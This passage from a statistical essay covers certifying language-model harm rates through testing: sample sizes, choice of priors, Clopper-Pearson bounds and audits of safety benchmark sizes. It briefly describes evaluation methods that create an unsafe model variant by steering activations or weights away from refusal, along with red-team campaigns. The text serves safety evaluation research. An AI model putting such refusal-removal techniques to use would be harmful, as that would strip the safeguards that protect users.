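| 2 | 627 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 772 | 0.39% |
| 4 | 912 | 0.44% |
| 5 | 1,048 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 1,692 | 0.59% |

The first harmful output raises the required number of trials by 174, the second by 155 and the third by 145. The increase keeps falling towards 100, the number of trials in which a model exactly at the 1% limit produces one harmful output on average. The required number of trials scales almost exactly with 1/T, so a test with T = 0.1% and one harmful output needs about 4,700 trials.

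The highest observed share of harmful outputs that a tester can accept rises slowly toward T as the test grows. Even when the test is large enough to allow ten harmful outputs, the observed share must be at least 40% below T.

### Why the true rate matters

The calculations so far take the test results as given, but the chance of a clean result depends on the model's true harm rate, θ. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing 298 trials without a harmful output. At 0.5%, still only half the limit, the chance is 22%.

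The table gives the chance of each verdict in the earlier example, with T = 1% and 500 trials. The verdict is "acceptable" for up to one harmful output and "unacceptable" for nine or more.

| True harm rate | Acceptable | Undecided | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 29% | 71% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| 2% | 0.05% | 33% | 67% |

The test rarely certifies a bad model. A model with a harm rate twice the limit would receive an "acceptable" verdict about once in 2,000 tests. However, the test often fails to certify a good model. Five hundred trials are usually enough to certify a model with a harm rate a tenth of the limit, but not one with a rate half the limit.

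With 2,000 trials, the tester can accept up to 12 harmful outputs, and a model with a 0.5% harm rate passes 79% of the time. A model with a 0.2% harm rate needs only 627 trials to pass 87% of the time.

Above 0.5% the numbers become unpleasant, and the reason is a race between two distances. After n trials the observed share k/n scatters around θ with a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The posterior for a rate near T has a standard deviation of about √(T(1 − T)/n). For 95% of the posterior to lie below T, the observed share has to fall about 1.645 of these posterior standard deviations below T. For that to happen 80% of the time, θ has to lie lower still, by about 0.84 of the share's own standard deviations. Both margins have to fit into the gap between θ and T:

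T − θ ≥ [1.645 √(T(1 − T)) + 0.84 √(θ(1 − θ))] / √n

Solving for n gives

n ≈ [1.645 √(T(1 − T)) + 0.84 √(θ(1 − θ))]² / (T − θ)²

As θ gets close to T, the top of this fraction hardly changes, but the bottom shrinks with the square of the gap. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of trials. With T = 1%, the formula gives about 2,000 trials for a model at 0.5%, 14,000 at 0.8% and 59,000 at 0.9%. (It relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the tester expects only one or two harmful outputs.)

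It also gives a more realistic planning figure than the rule of three. A model whose true harm rate is half the threshold T needs about 20/T trials. For a threshold of 0.1%, that is 20,000 trials, compared with the 3,000 that would be enough if none of them produced harm.

A published benchmark also had too few items to reach a verdict. *AusClinBench* (2026), which scores language models on current Australian clinical policy, uses a rule with three outcomes and a pass mark of 95%. Its leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 items right (92.7%), with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the verdict was "undecided". If the model kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 items would put the whole interval below the pass mark. The gap of 2.3 percentage points was too narrow to resolve with 137 items, even though it is wide compared with the gaps that matter for rare harms.

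### How much can a clean result prove?

Kaur approaches the sample size through the strength of evidence. A test's *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which any one result could shift the odds between an unsafe harm rate, pᵤ, and a safe one, pₛ, given the testing budget. Kaur usually sets pₛ at half of pᵤ.

The strongest possible evidence for the safe rate is a clean result. Its likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the result under the unsafe rate divided by its probability under the safe one, is

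[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

The factors of 14 and 1.3 quoted earlier for 520 clean trials come from this formula. Rescoring or reformatting the same answers can't improve on the ceiling, because doing so adds no information about the model.

How small the likelihood ratio has to be follows from L, the cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. Kaur's deployment rule requires a ratio of at most 1/(L × O₀), where O₀ is the odds that the model is unsafe before testing. With L = 100 and even odds, that is a hundredfold shift. Kaur's table lists the clean trials needed for this and for weaker goals:

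| Goal | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards safe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unsafe model passes under 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The hundredfold shift needs 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, which is within easy reach, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

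Kaur then supposes that no benchmark can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, a clean result shifts the odds less than twofold if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The boundary for a hundredfold shift is about 9 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't assert that any particular hazard, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, lies below the boundary, since nobody has measured those rates well. But if one does, enlarging the benchmark won't help, and the case has to rest on other evidence.

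The figure of 100,000 is less firm than the rest of the argument. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries from five open models, which is over three million answers per model. Generating text takes little enough compute, at least for small models, to move the boundary down by a factor of ten or more. Finding 100,000 independent prompts is much harder, and Angell and colleagues had only 313.

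A better attacker can also move the boundary. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign counts as one trial and succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold towards safe. The same shift would take about 4,400 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds, its failure would not change the odds. A high attack success rate therefore helps only if safe models resist the attack. Kaur made up these success rates to show the arithmetic, and measuring them requires reference models whose safety the tester already knows.

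### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used suites, taking only the number of prompts from the suites and assuming the harm rates. For the five suites whose sizes Kaur gives, the table also lists the lowest threshold that a run with no harmful responses would certify under a flat prior.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance that a model with a 0.1% harm rate comes out clean | Lowest T a clean result certifies |
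|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 78% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67% | 0.74% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 12% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts to keep false acceptance below 5% for a model with a harm rate of 1%. None has enough for a harm rate of 0.1%, which would take 2,995 prompts. The suites are worse at comparing models. To have an 80% probability of detecting that a new model's harm rate is half the old model's 1%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. The best suite in the audit has a 59% probability of detecting that difference.

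The audit measures only benchmark size. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither could certify a rate of harmful output, no matter how many prompts it had. Kaur concedes that putting all eight benchmarks on one scale is a simplification, but argues that it is justified because people cite all of them to support the same sort of deployment claim.

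### Two points or a whole range

Kaur's numbers are very close to the flat-prior numbers, and in one case they are the same. With T = 1%, a tester needs 458 clean trials to shift the odds tenfold, and the same number to put 99% of a flat-prior posterior below T. But the conclusions differ, because a tenfold shift from even odds gives the safe rate a probability of 91%.

The gap arises because Kaur's comparison allows only two rates. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% would complete 458 trials without a failure only 10% of the time, so a clean result is unlikely under both hypotheses, though less unlikely under the safe one. A ROPE test also counts rates close to zero, which make a clean result much more likely. These rates hold most of the posterior probability and bring the total probability below T to 99%.

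With more data, the two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the true rate is 0.8% and the tester compares 1% with 0.5%. The comparison favours the rate that makes the data more probable, which is 1% when the observed harm rate is above 0.72%. Over a long test, the evidence would increasingly favour the "unsafe" rate of 1%, even though the model's true rate is within a 1% limit. A ROPE test with T = 1% would return "acceptable" after roughly 14,000 trials.

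Both answers are valid because they address different questions. Comparing two points suits a tester who needs a margin between safe and unsafe rates, and it requires only prior odds instead of a prior for every possible rate. Readers can also combine the likelihood ratio with different prior odds. For certifying that a rate is below T, the ROPE test matches the claim more closely, because a model with a 0.8% harm rate satisfies a 1% limit.

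### When the threshold is too low for sampling

For some harms even 0.001% is too high. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur thousands of times daily. Certifying a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, do the same calculation for one in a billion and get three billion trials.

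Ray and Thakkar show how to reduce the number of test runs for ordinary software. If a tool can prove that a program never fails on most of its inputs, the tester needs to sample only from the rest. When the unproven inputs make up a share w of actual use, the required number of clean runs falls from 3/T to 3w/T. If w is one in a thousand, three billion runs become three million. Nobody has a comparable proof technique for a large language model's answers to arbitrary prompts, so a tester would probably have to prove the safety of something simpler around the model, such as a hard-coded filter that blocks certain requests.

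Other researchers use *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, then sample answers from that version. If the original model was 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful output. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a single query. The method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

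They also found that testing a single answer per query can miss most of the queries that sometimes produce harmful output. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of the 313 queries, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each query, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the unsafe version by adjusting the model's weights. They tested the method on events whose probabilities they could work out independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to check, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, including the training. But for such events on the small GPT-2 model, with 128 samples per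 estimate, 95% of the estimates were on average within only about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, a factor of 16. If T is one in ten million, an estimate of one in a hundred million would therefore be weak evidence that the true rate is below T.

The main danger with importance sampling is *under-coverage*. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original model also produces, most runs miss that kind and their estimates are too low. Occasionally a run includes one such answer, and its enormous weight dominates the estimate.

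Liu and colleagues avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful and drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate. The estimate is right on average even if they misjudge which answers to copy, though poor guesses make it noisier. A run that produces no harmful answers still gives an estimate of zero.

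A tester can't feed these results into the beta posterior, which needs a count of harmful outputs among independent trials. Weighted samples need a different likelihood, and their uncertainty is hard to state because the sample may miss the answers that matter most. Ray and Thakkar point out that many rare-event methods report only an estimate, or an interval that becomes reliable only with very many samples. These methods are better suited to roughly estimating θ than to certifying that it is below T.

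### Bounds from the model's output tree

A tester with access to the model's next-token probabilities does not need random sampling (a token is a word or part of a word). The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The total probability of the harmful answers found so far is a lower limit on the true harm probability, because unexplored answers can only add to it.

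Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search this tree by favouring branches where the model's activations resemble those of harmful answers. In one experiment they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and used a list of forbidden terms to judge the answers. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, plain sampling found no harmful answer, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to about 5%. The tree search gave a proven lower bound of 4 in 10 million at the standard temperature of 1.

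That is enough to fail the model on this prompt if T is one in ten million, and bad luck in sampling can't overturn the verdict. But a lower limit can never show that a model is safe, because when the search finds nothing, the harm may be in a part of the tree that it didn't reach.

Certification also needs an upper limit on the harm probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both lower and upper limits by tracking how much of the probability is still unexplored. All of it is unexplored at the start, so the limits are 0 and 100%. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer by one token and passes finished answers to the judge. The lower limit is the total probability of the answers judged harmful, and the upper limit adds the probability still unexplored. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves all the answers above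 a given probability in fewer steps.

A prompt is "safe" if the upper limit is low enough, "risky" if the lower limit is too high, and "open" otherwise. These labels resemble the three verdicts of a ROPE test, but they involve no prior or sampling error, so they are correct whenever the judge is. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes.

Wadhwa and colleagues set the limit at a 10% chance of a violating answer, far looser than AILuminate's standard for "Excellent". Their program found Qwen3-4B safe on 142 of 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text and risky on 54, and it reached no verdict on the other 104. On average, answers making up 22% of the probability remained unexplored. To certify a limit of 0.1% on a prompt, the program would have to explore answers making up at least 99.9% of the probability, and the rarest answers are the most numerous and the slowest to work through.

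Each of these verdicts covers one prompt, but a harm rate is an average over a whole source of prompts. To bound the rate over a large set of adversarial prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 at random and counted the risky verdicts. In a task about leaking email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that each of the five models was risky on at least 42% of the set. Drawing prompts at random reintroduces ordinary sampling error, so the test can still miss a rare kind of dangerous prompt.

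The method also works only with short answers so far. Wadhwa and colleagues capped them at 16 or 32 tokens because the number of branches grows very quickly with length, but useful instructions for doing harm would usually run to hundreds of tokens.

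## How much does the prior change the verdict?

The trial counts so far came from a flat prior. Other priors can certify the same model with far fewer trials, or demand more.

### Default priors on a clean result

The best-known alternative default is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which comes from a general rule of the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Its curve rises steeply towards 0 and towards 1. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3) instead, because the true rate is then about as likely to lie above the observed share as below it, provided the test produced at least one event. For T = 1% and a clean result, the posterior-mass rule gives:

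| Prior | Prior mass below 1% | Clean trials needed for "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 1% | 298 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.4% | 191 |
| Kerman's neutral prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 12% | 147 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 48% | 1 |

The last row is absurd, and Kerman uses a similar case to argue against such extreme priors, which the literature often describes as noninformative.

After n clean trials, the posterior density at each harm rate θ is proportional to the prior density times (1 − θ)ⁿ. For n = 200, that factor is 0.98 at a harm rate of 0.01%, 0.82 at 0.1%, 0.13 at 1% and 0.02 at 2%. A clean run therefore greatly lowers the probability of high rates but hardly distinguishes between very low ones. With a prior that puts more probability near zero, the posterior probability that the harm rate is below the threshold reaches 95% after fewer clean trials.

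The choice of prior matters most when harm is rare. The first parameter of the posterior is a + k, so the prior's a has more influence when k is small. With ten harmful outputs, this parameter is 11 under the flat prior and 10.5 under the Jeffreys prior, and certification takes 1,692 and about 1,630 trials respectively. With no harmful outputs, the parameter is 1 under the flat prior and 0.5 under the Jeffreys prior. Lowering the threshold and running a longer test doesn't reduce the relative gap. At T = 0.1%, the flat prior requires 2,994 clean trials and the Jeffreys prior about 1,920, the same ratio as at the higher threshold.

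Statisticians don't agree on a default prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the flat prior among the noninformative candidates. Beta(1, 0), a close relative of the flat prior, reproduces the Clopper-Pearson upper bound exactly. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, take the disagreement as evidence that no default is objective here. They add that the symmetric noninformative priors all put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is usually unreasonable for a rare event, and they recommend basing the prior on what people already know.

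### Borrowing from an earlier version

A tester usually knows how the previous version did. Suppose it produced two harmful outputs in 500 trials. Updating a flat prior with that result gives a posterior of Beta(3, 499), which the tester can use as the prior for the new version. The new version then needs 127 clean trials, rather than the 298 it would need with a flat prior. Five harmful outputs in the old test would instead raise the requirement to 548, which would give a developer a reason to leave the old test out of the prior.

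The saving of 171 trials depends on the two versions having the same harm rate. If fine-tuning raised the new version's rate to 2%, twice the limit, it would still have a 7.7% chance of completing 127 trials without harm, compared with 0.24% for 298 trials.

Winkler and colleagues build an informative prior without pooling any counts. An old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. They choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%, which gives Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients, the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, against 1.8% by the rule of three. The sum of the two parameters of a beta prior is usually read as the size of an imaginary earlier sample, which here is only 28 patients. Yet with this prior the new agent would pass at a limit of 1% before anyone had received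 it, because more than 95% of the prior's mass already lies below 1%. Prior sample size is therefore a poor guide to how much a prior contributes when the limit is far above the prior's mean.

A compromise is to give the old data partial weight. The *power prior* does this by raising their likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, so that w = 0 ignores the old data and w = 1 pools them fully. For harm rates, this means adding w times the old counts to the prior. At w = 0.5, the old test above counts as one harmful output in 250 trials.

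| Weight on the old test | Clean trials needed | Chance of passing at a 1% harm rate | Chance of passing at a 2% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 222 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 127 | 28% | 7.7% |

*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives an optimal weight w for the old data, which equals 1 when they are fully compatible with the new data. Another approach is to estimate w from the data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that, with a beta prior on w, this approach can discard conflicting old data completely but can never completely pool old data that agree with the new. It also shows that this result holds approximately for counts like these.

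That error is cautious, but it does little to prevent false acceptance. A new version with a 2% harm rate passes only if it happens to produce no harmful output in the test, and that result looks compatible with the old version's data. The automatic discount is therefore weakest when the tester needs it. It seems better to choose w before the test, based on a judgement of how much the model changed.

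### A lump of probability at zero

Some engineers think a system may be entirely free of a certain fault. A prior can express this by putting a lump of probability on θ = 0 exactly and spreading the rest evenly. Each clean trial then shifts probability toward the lump, because a clean result is certain if the harm rate is zero. With T = 1%, a lump of 50% makes 16 clean trials enough for "acceptable", and a lump of 10% makes 75 enough. A lump of 1% lowers the requirement from 298 with no lump to 191, the same number as under the Jeffreys prior.

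One harmful output rules out a harm rate of zero, which eliminates the lump of prior probability there. The posterior is then the same as it would have been without the lump, and the tester needs 472 trials in all.

A harm rate of exactly zero can be a reasonable hypothesis for a small program that engineers have verified, but it is hard to defend for a language model that samples its answers at random. Angell and colleagues found that a query that looks safe after one answer can still draw a harmful one over thousands of samples. Placing prior probability on a rate of exactly zero might suit a hard-coded filter, but for the model itself it mostly reduces the evidence needed for certification.

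### Looking for the worst prior

Researchers in software reliability take a different approach to choosing a prior, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method finds the prior least favourable to the claim among the infinitely many that fit those beliefs.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. For harm rates, the assessor would state a confidence q that the harm rate θ is at most a goal ε, and a floor below which θ cannot lie. For a car, the floor reflects failures that software cannot prevent, such as a burst tyre. The claim is that θ ≤ T, where T > ε. The paper proves in three steps that the worst prior has only two points.

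1. Split the possible rates into three ranges: up to ε, from ε to T, and above T. Within each range, some single rate predicts the data exactly as well as the whole range does on average. Moving all of the range's probability to that rate leaves the posterior probability of the claim unchanged, so only priors with three points need checking.
2. The middle range supports the claim, and the assessor never said that it holds any probability. Moving its share to the range above T always weakens the claim, so the worst prior leaves it empty.
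3. Put the lower point where it explains the data as badly as possible, and the upper point where it explains them as well as possible. After a clean result, low rates always explain the data better than high ones, so the lower point goes to ε, the top of its range, and the upper point goes to T, the bottom of its range.

With n clean trials, the posterior probability that θ ≤ T is therefore at least

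q(1 − ε)ⁿ / [q(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − T)ⁿ]

For T = 1% and ε = 0.1%, an assessor who starts 90% confident that the model meets the goal needs 83 clean trials to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% needs 326, and one who starts at 10% needs 569. The method can require fewer or more clean trials than the flat prior, depending on q.

Self-driving cars follow the same pattern. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and Zhao and colleagues suppose that a company aims to be 100 times safer. A standard frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that the company's cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the company had met its goal, and 476 million if the assessor was only 10% confident.

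A tester needs grounds for setting q at 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars, these can come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Language models have few parts like that, so a tester would struggle to justify 90%. If an assessor's only prior belief is a probability q that the harm rate is at most ε = 0.1%, no number of clean trials can support a stricter limit. The worst-case probability that the rate is below T = 0.05% is zero, because all of q might lie between 0.05% and 0.1%.

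### When the answer is no support at all

A harmful output changes which prior is worst. The lower point moves to the floor, where harm is so improbable that a single instance is strong evidence against it. Take q = 90%, T = 1% and ε = 0.1% again, with a floor of 0.001%. One harmful output raises the number of trials required from 83 to 764, compared with a rise from 298 to 472 under the flat prior. If the assessor sets no floor, the lower point moves to zero. The harmful output then rules that point out, so the worst-case probability of the claim stays at zero however many clean trials follow.

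Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a related result for the claim that software will handle its next m uses without failing. If the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges, then after any failure the worst-case probability of the claim is zero, however many successes were also observed. The worst prior puts all of the lower range's prior probability on a failure rate of zero, which the observed failure rules out, and all of the upper range's on a rate close to 100%.

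Salako and Muhammad disagree that this is too conservative. In their view, a zero shows how little the assessor's stated beliefs can support, and the remedy is evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Even that evidence may not be enough. For example, if the target is an 82% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 uses, and the assessor's middle range extends above about two failures in 10,000, the target can never be met after one failure.

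Salako and Muhammad also measured how much more evidence an assessor needs after stating only part of a prior. They took the flat prior and kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of failure rate. To show a 99% chance of handling the next 46 uses, an assessor needs 4,602 successes without a failure under the full flat prior. Under the worst prior that agrees with it on the three ranges, the assessor needs 46,861 when the middle range ends at one in 10,000. Much of the reduction in testing under the flat prior therefore comes from its detailed shape, which few assessors could defend. The worst priors are odd too, since nobody believes that a harm rate must be one of two or three exact values. Salako and Muhammad say that these priors are a way of testing how much a claim relies on things the assessor never asserted, and do not represent the assessor's own beliefs.

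A prior that is conservative about one quantity can be optimistic about another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a bound on the failure rate gives an optimistic estimate of the average failure rate. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as a conservative false-positive rate puts the chance that the baby is ill at 1.8%, whereas their informative prior gives 5.3%. A red-team tester who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for the judge would make the same mistake and dismiss harmful answers as false alarms.

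### An old version that looks too good

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to evidence from an earlier version, where the assessor has some confidence that the new one is no worse. With complete confidence, all the old miles count for the new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles needed to certify it. If the confidence is 99%, the new version needs about 19 million more. If it is 80%, the new version needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did. The assessor has replaced a strong belief that the new version meets the goal with a weaker one about how the two versions compare.

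Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version weaken the case for the new one. They raise the probability that the old version was nearly perfect, and the worst-case prior pairs a nearly perfect old version with a new one whose failure rate is at the limit. This effect is specific to worst-case priors, but the worry carries over to AI models, because an excellent record for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's unless someone can explain why the change between them was harmless.

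### A range of posteriors for language models

A tester can update a whole set of priors, rather than just the single worst one, and report the range of results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HIP-LLM. An assessor might say that a model's success rate at reasoning tasks is probably between 80% and 90%, and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 earlier observations. HIP-LLM tries many priors within such ranges, updates each on the test results, and reports the lowest and highest posterior curves. It also shares information between related kinds of task, so results on basic Python problems affect the estimate for data-science code.

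Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. These measure failed tasks, not harmful outputs, and the method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, the medians from the different priors spanned about 0.4 percentage points with 1,900 tasks and 0.06 points with 19,000, when the weight of each task type came from the size of its dataset. (In the other two settings with 19,000 tasks, the reported medians fall outside the 90% interval reported beside them, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion.)

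The narrowing is expected when a model fails four times in ten, because thousands of failures soon outweigh the prior. It wouldn't happen in the same way for rare harms. When a test finds no failures, the ratio between the Jeffreys and flat bounds stays the same however long the test is. A tester who adapted the idea could return "acceptable" only if every prior in the set gave at least a 95% probability that the harm rate is below the threshold.

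### Can a developer choose the verdict?

The obvious objection to these tests is that whoever picks the prior can determine the verdict. After 200 trials with no harm and a limit of T = 1%, the flat prior puts 86.7% of the posterior below the limit and the verdict is "undecided", while the Jeffreys prior puts 95.5% below it and the verdict is "acceptable". A developer who wanted a certificate could choose the Jeffreys prior and cite a respectable textbook to defend the choice.

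Drug regulators face the same problem. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol and to address its influence on the results. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists safeguards for borrowed data and advance calculation of how the design performs among the draft's core expectations. For a harm test, that calculation gives the chance that a bad model passes. It makes the Jeffreys prior look riskier, because a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes the 191-trial test under that prior 15% of the time, compared with 5% for the 298-trial test under the flat prior.

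So a tester should write down the prior along with T. This safeguard is weaker if the developer has already run similar prompts in private and knows roughly what the results will be. That is a reason for an outside evaluator or a regulator to choose the prior.

The FDA draft also has a section on sceptical priors, which are weighted against the claim being tested. For T = 1%, one could use Beta(2, 100), whose mean is about 2%. It requires 372 clean trials, 74 more than the flat prior, even though it puts 27% of its mass below the limit, compared with 1% for the flat prior. Most of the flat prior's mass is on rates like 30% or 70%, which a handful of clean trials make implausible. The sceptical prior puts most of its remaining mass just above the limit, on the rates that are hardest to rule out.

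The last reply is to report the verdict under several priors. According to a summary by Becaris Publishing, the FDA draft recommends analyses with alternative plausible priors and with different degrees of borrowing. For 300 clean trials and T = 1%, such a report might read:

| Prior | Posterior mass below 1% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 98.6% | acceptable |
| Flat | 95.1% | acceptable |
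| Sceptical, Beta(2, 100) | 91.0% | undecided |
| Worst case, 90% confident that θ ≤ 0.1% | 99.3% | acceptable |
| Worst case, 10% confident that θ ≤ 0.1% | 62.7% | undecided |

Readers can then see that the certificate depends on some prior trust in the model. If the verdicts conflict, the developer can often just run more trials. Here, 72 more clean trials would be enough to certify the model under the sceptical prior, and another 269 would be enough under the more doubtful of the two worst cases. Running them is easier than settling whose prior is right. At T = 0.01% the same gaps grow to thousands or tens of thousands of trials, so that dispute is harder to avoid.

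## How do the verdicts compare with those from frequentist bounds?

A tester who doesn't want to defend a prior can get the same three kinds of verdict from confidence bounds, which need only n, k and T. The two approaches almost always agree on which models are acceptable. They disagree more often about which are unacceptable, mostly in short tests.

### A three-way rule from Clopper-Pearson bounds

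The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, U, is the harm rate at which a test of n trials would produce k or fewer harmful outputs only 5% of the time. The lower bound, L, is the harm rate at which it would produce k or more only 5% of the time. After a clean result, U is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) and L is zero. The three verdicts follow directly:

- If U is below T, the model is acceptable.
- If L is above T, the model is unacceptable.
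- If T lies between L and U, the test is undecided.

In the 500-trial example with T = 1%, one harmful output gives a frequentist upper bound of 0.95%, so the model passes. Nine harmful outputs give a lower bound of 0.94%, so the frequentist test is undecided, whereas the posterior-mass rule with a flat prior gives "unacceptable". The two rules agree on every other count, and both reject the model at ten harmful outputs.

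Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, which allows 2.5% at each end. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) defines the Clopper-Pearson interval this way. Basing the verdict on that interval makes the test stricter. With T = 1% and 500 trials, the test accepts only if there are no harmful outputs and rejects only if there are at least 11. The minimum number of trials needed to certify the model, when none produces a harmful output, rises from 299 to 368.

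Statisticians call these bounds "exact", meaning that their guarantee holds at every sample size, not only in the limit of large ones (*Exact, narrow and fast*, 2026). The name is a little misleading, because the bounds cover the true rate at least as often as promised and usually more often. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) found that two-sided intervals with a nominal level of 68% had coverage far above 68%.

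Counts are whole numbers, so the tester can't set the false acceptance rate to exactly 5%. With T = 1% and 472 trials, a model passes only if it produces no harmful outputs, and a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes 0.9% of the time. With 473 trials, one harmful output is allowed, and that model passes 4.98% of the time. The extra trial also helps safer models, raising the pass rate for a harm rate of 0.2% from 39% to 76%. A tester should therefore choose a value of n at which the test first allows one more harmful output, and the same applies to the flat-prior test.

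### The priors behind the bounds

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound U is the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, and the lower bound L is the 5th percentile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. Both distributions are posteriors, and *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out that the first comes from a Beta(1, 0) prior and the second from a Beta(0, 1) prior. Neither prior is a true probability distribution, because the area under each curve is infinite. Clopper-Pearson therefore uses a prior concentrated near a harm rate of 100% when testing for a pass, and one concentrated near zero when testing for a fail.

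The flat prior's posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). It includes one more harmless trial than the posterior behind U, so the flat-prior test always needs one fewer trial to pass a model. At T = 1%, the test needs 298 trials instead of 299 with no harmful outputs, and 472 instead of 473 with one. The flat prior's posterior also includes one more *harmful* trial than the posterior behind L, so the flat-prior test rejects the model at nine harmful outputs, whereas Clopper-Pearson rejects it at ten.

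*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as the flat-prior interval with the prior information removed. Banks also have to estimate the rate of a rare event when their loans hardly ever default. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) shows that the usual upper confidence bound on a default rate equals a Bayesian bound under a prior it calls conservative.

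Clopper-Pearson avoids a problem that *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites in favor of Bayesian intervals, which is that the standard frequentist interval breaks down when an event never occurs. This happens with the textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors, because the standard error is zero when no harm is observed. A tester who used that interval would certify any model after one harmless answer, whereas the Clopper-Pearson upper bound would still be 95%.

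### One harmful output in a short test

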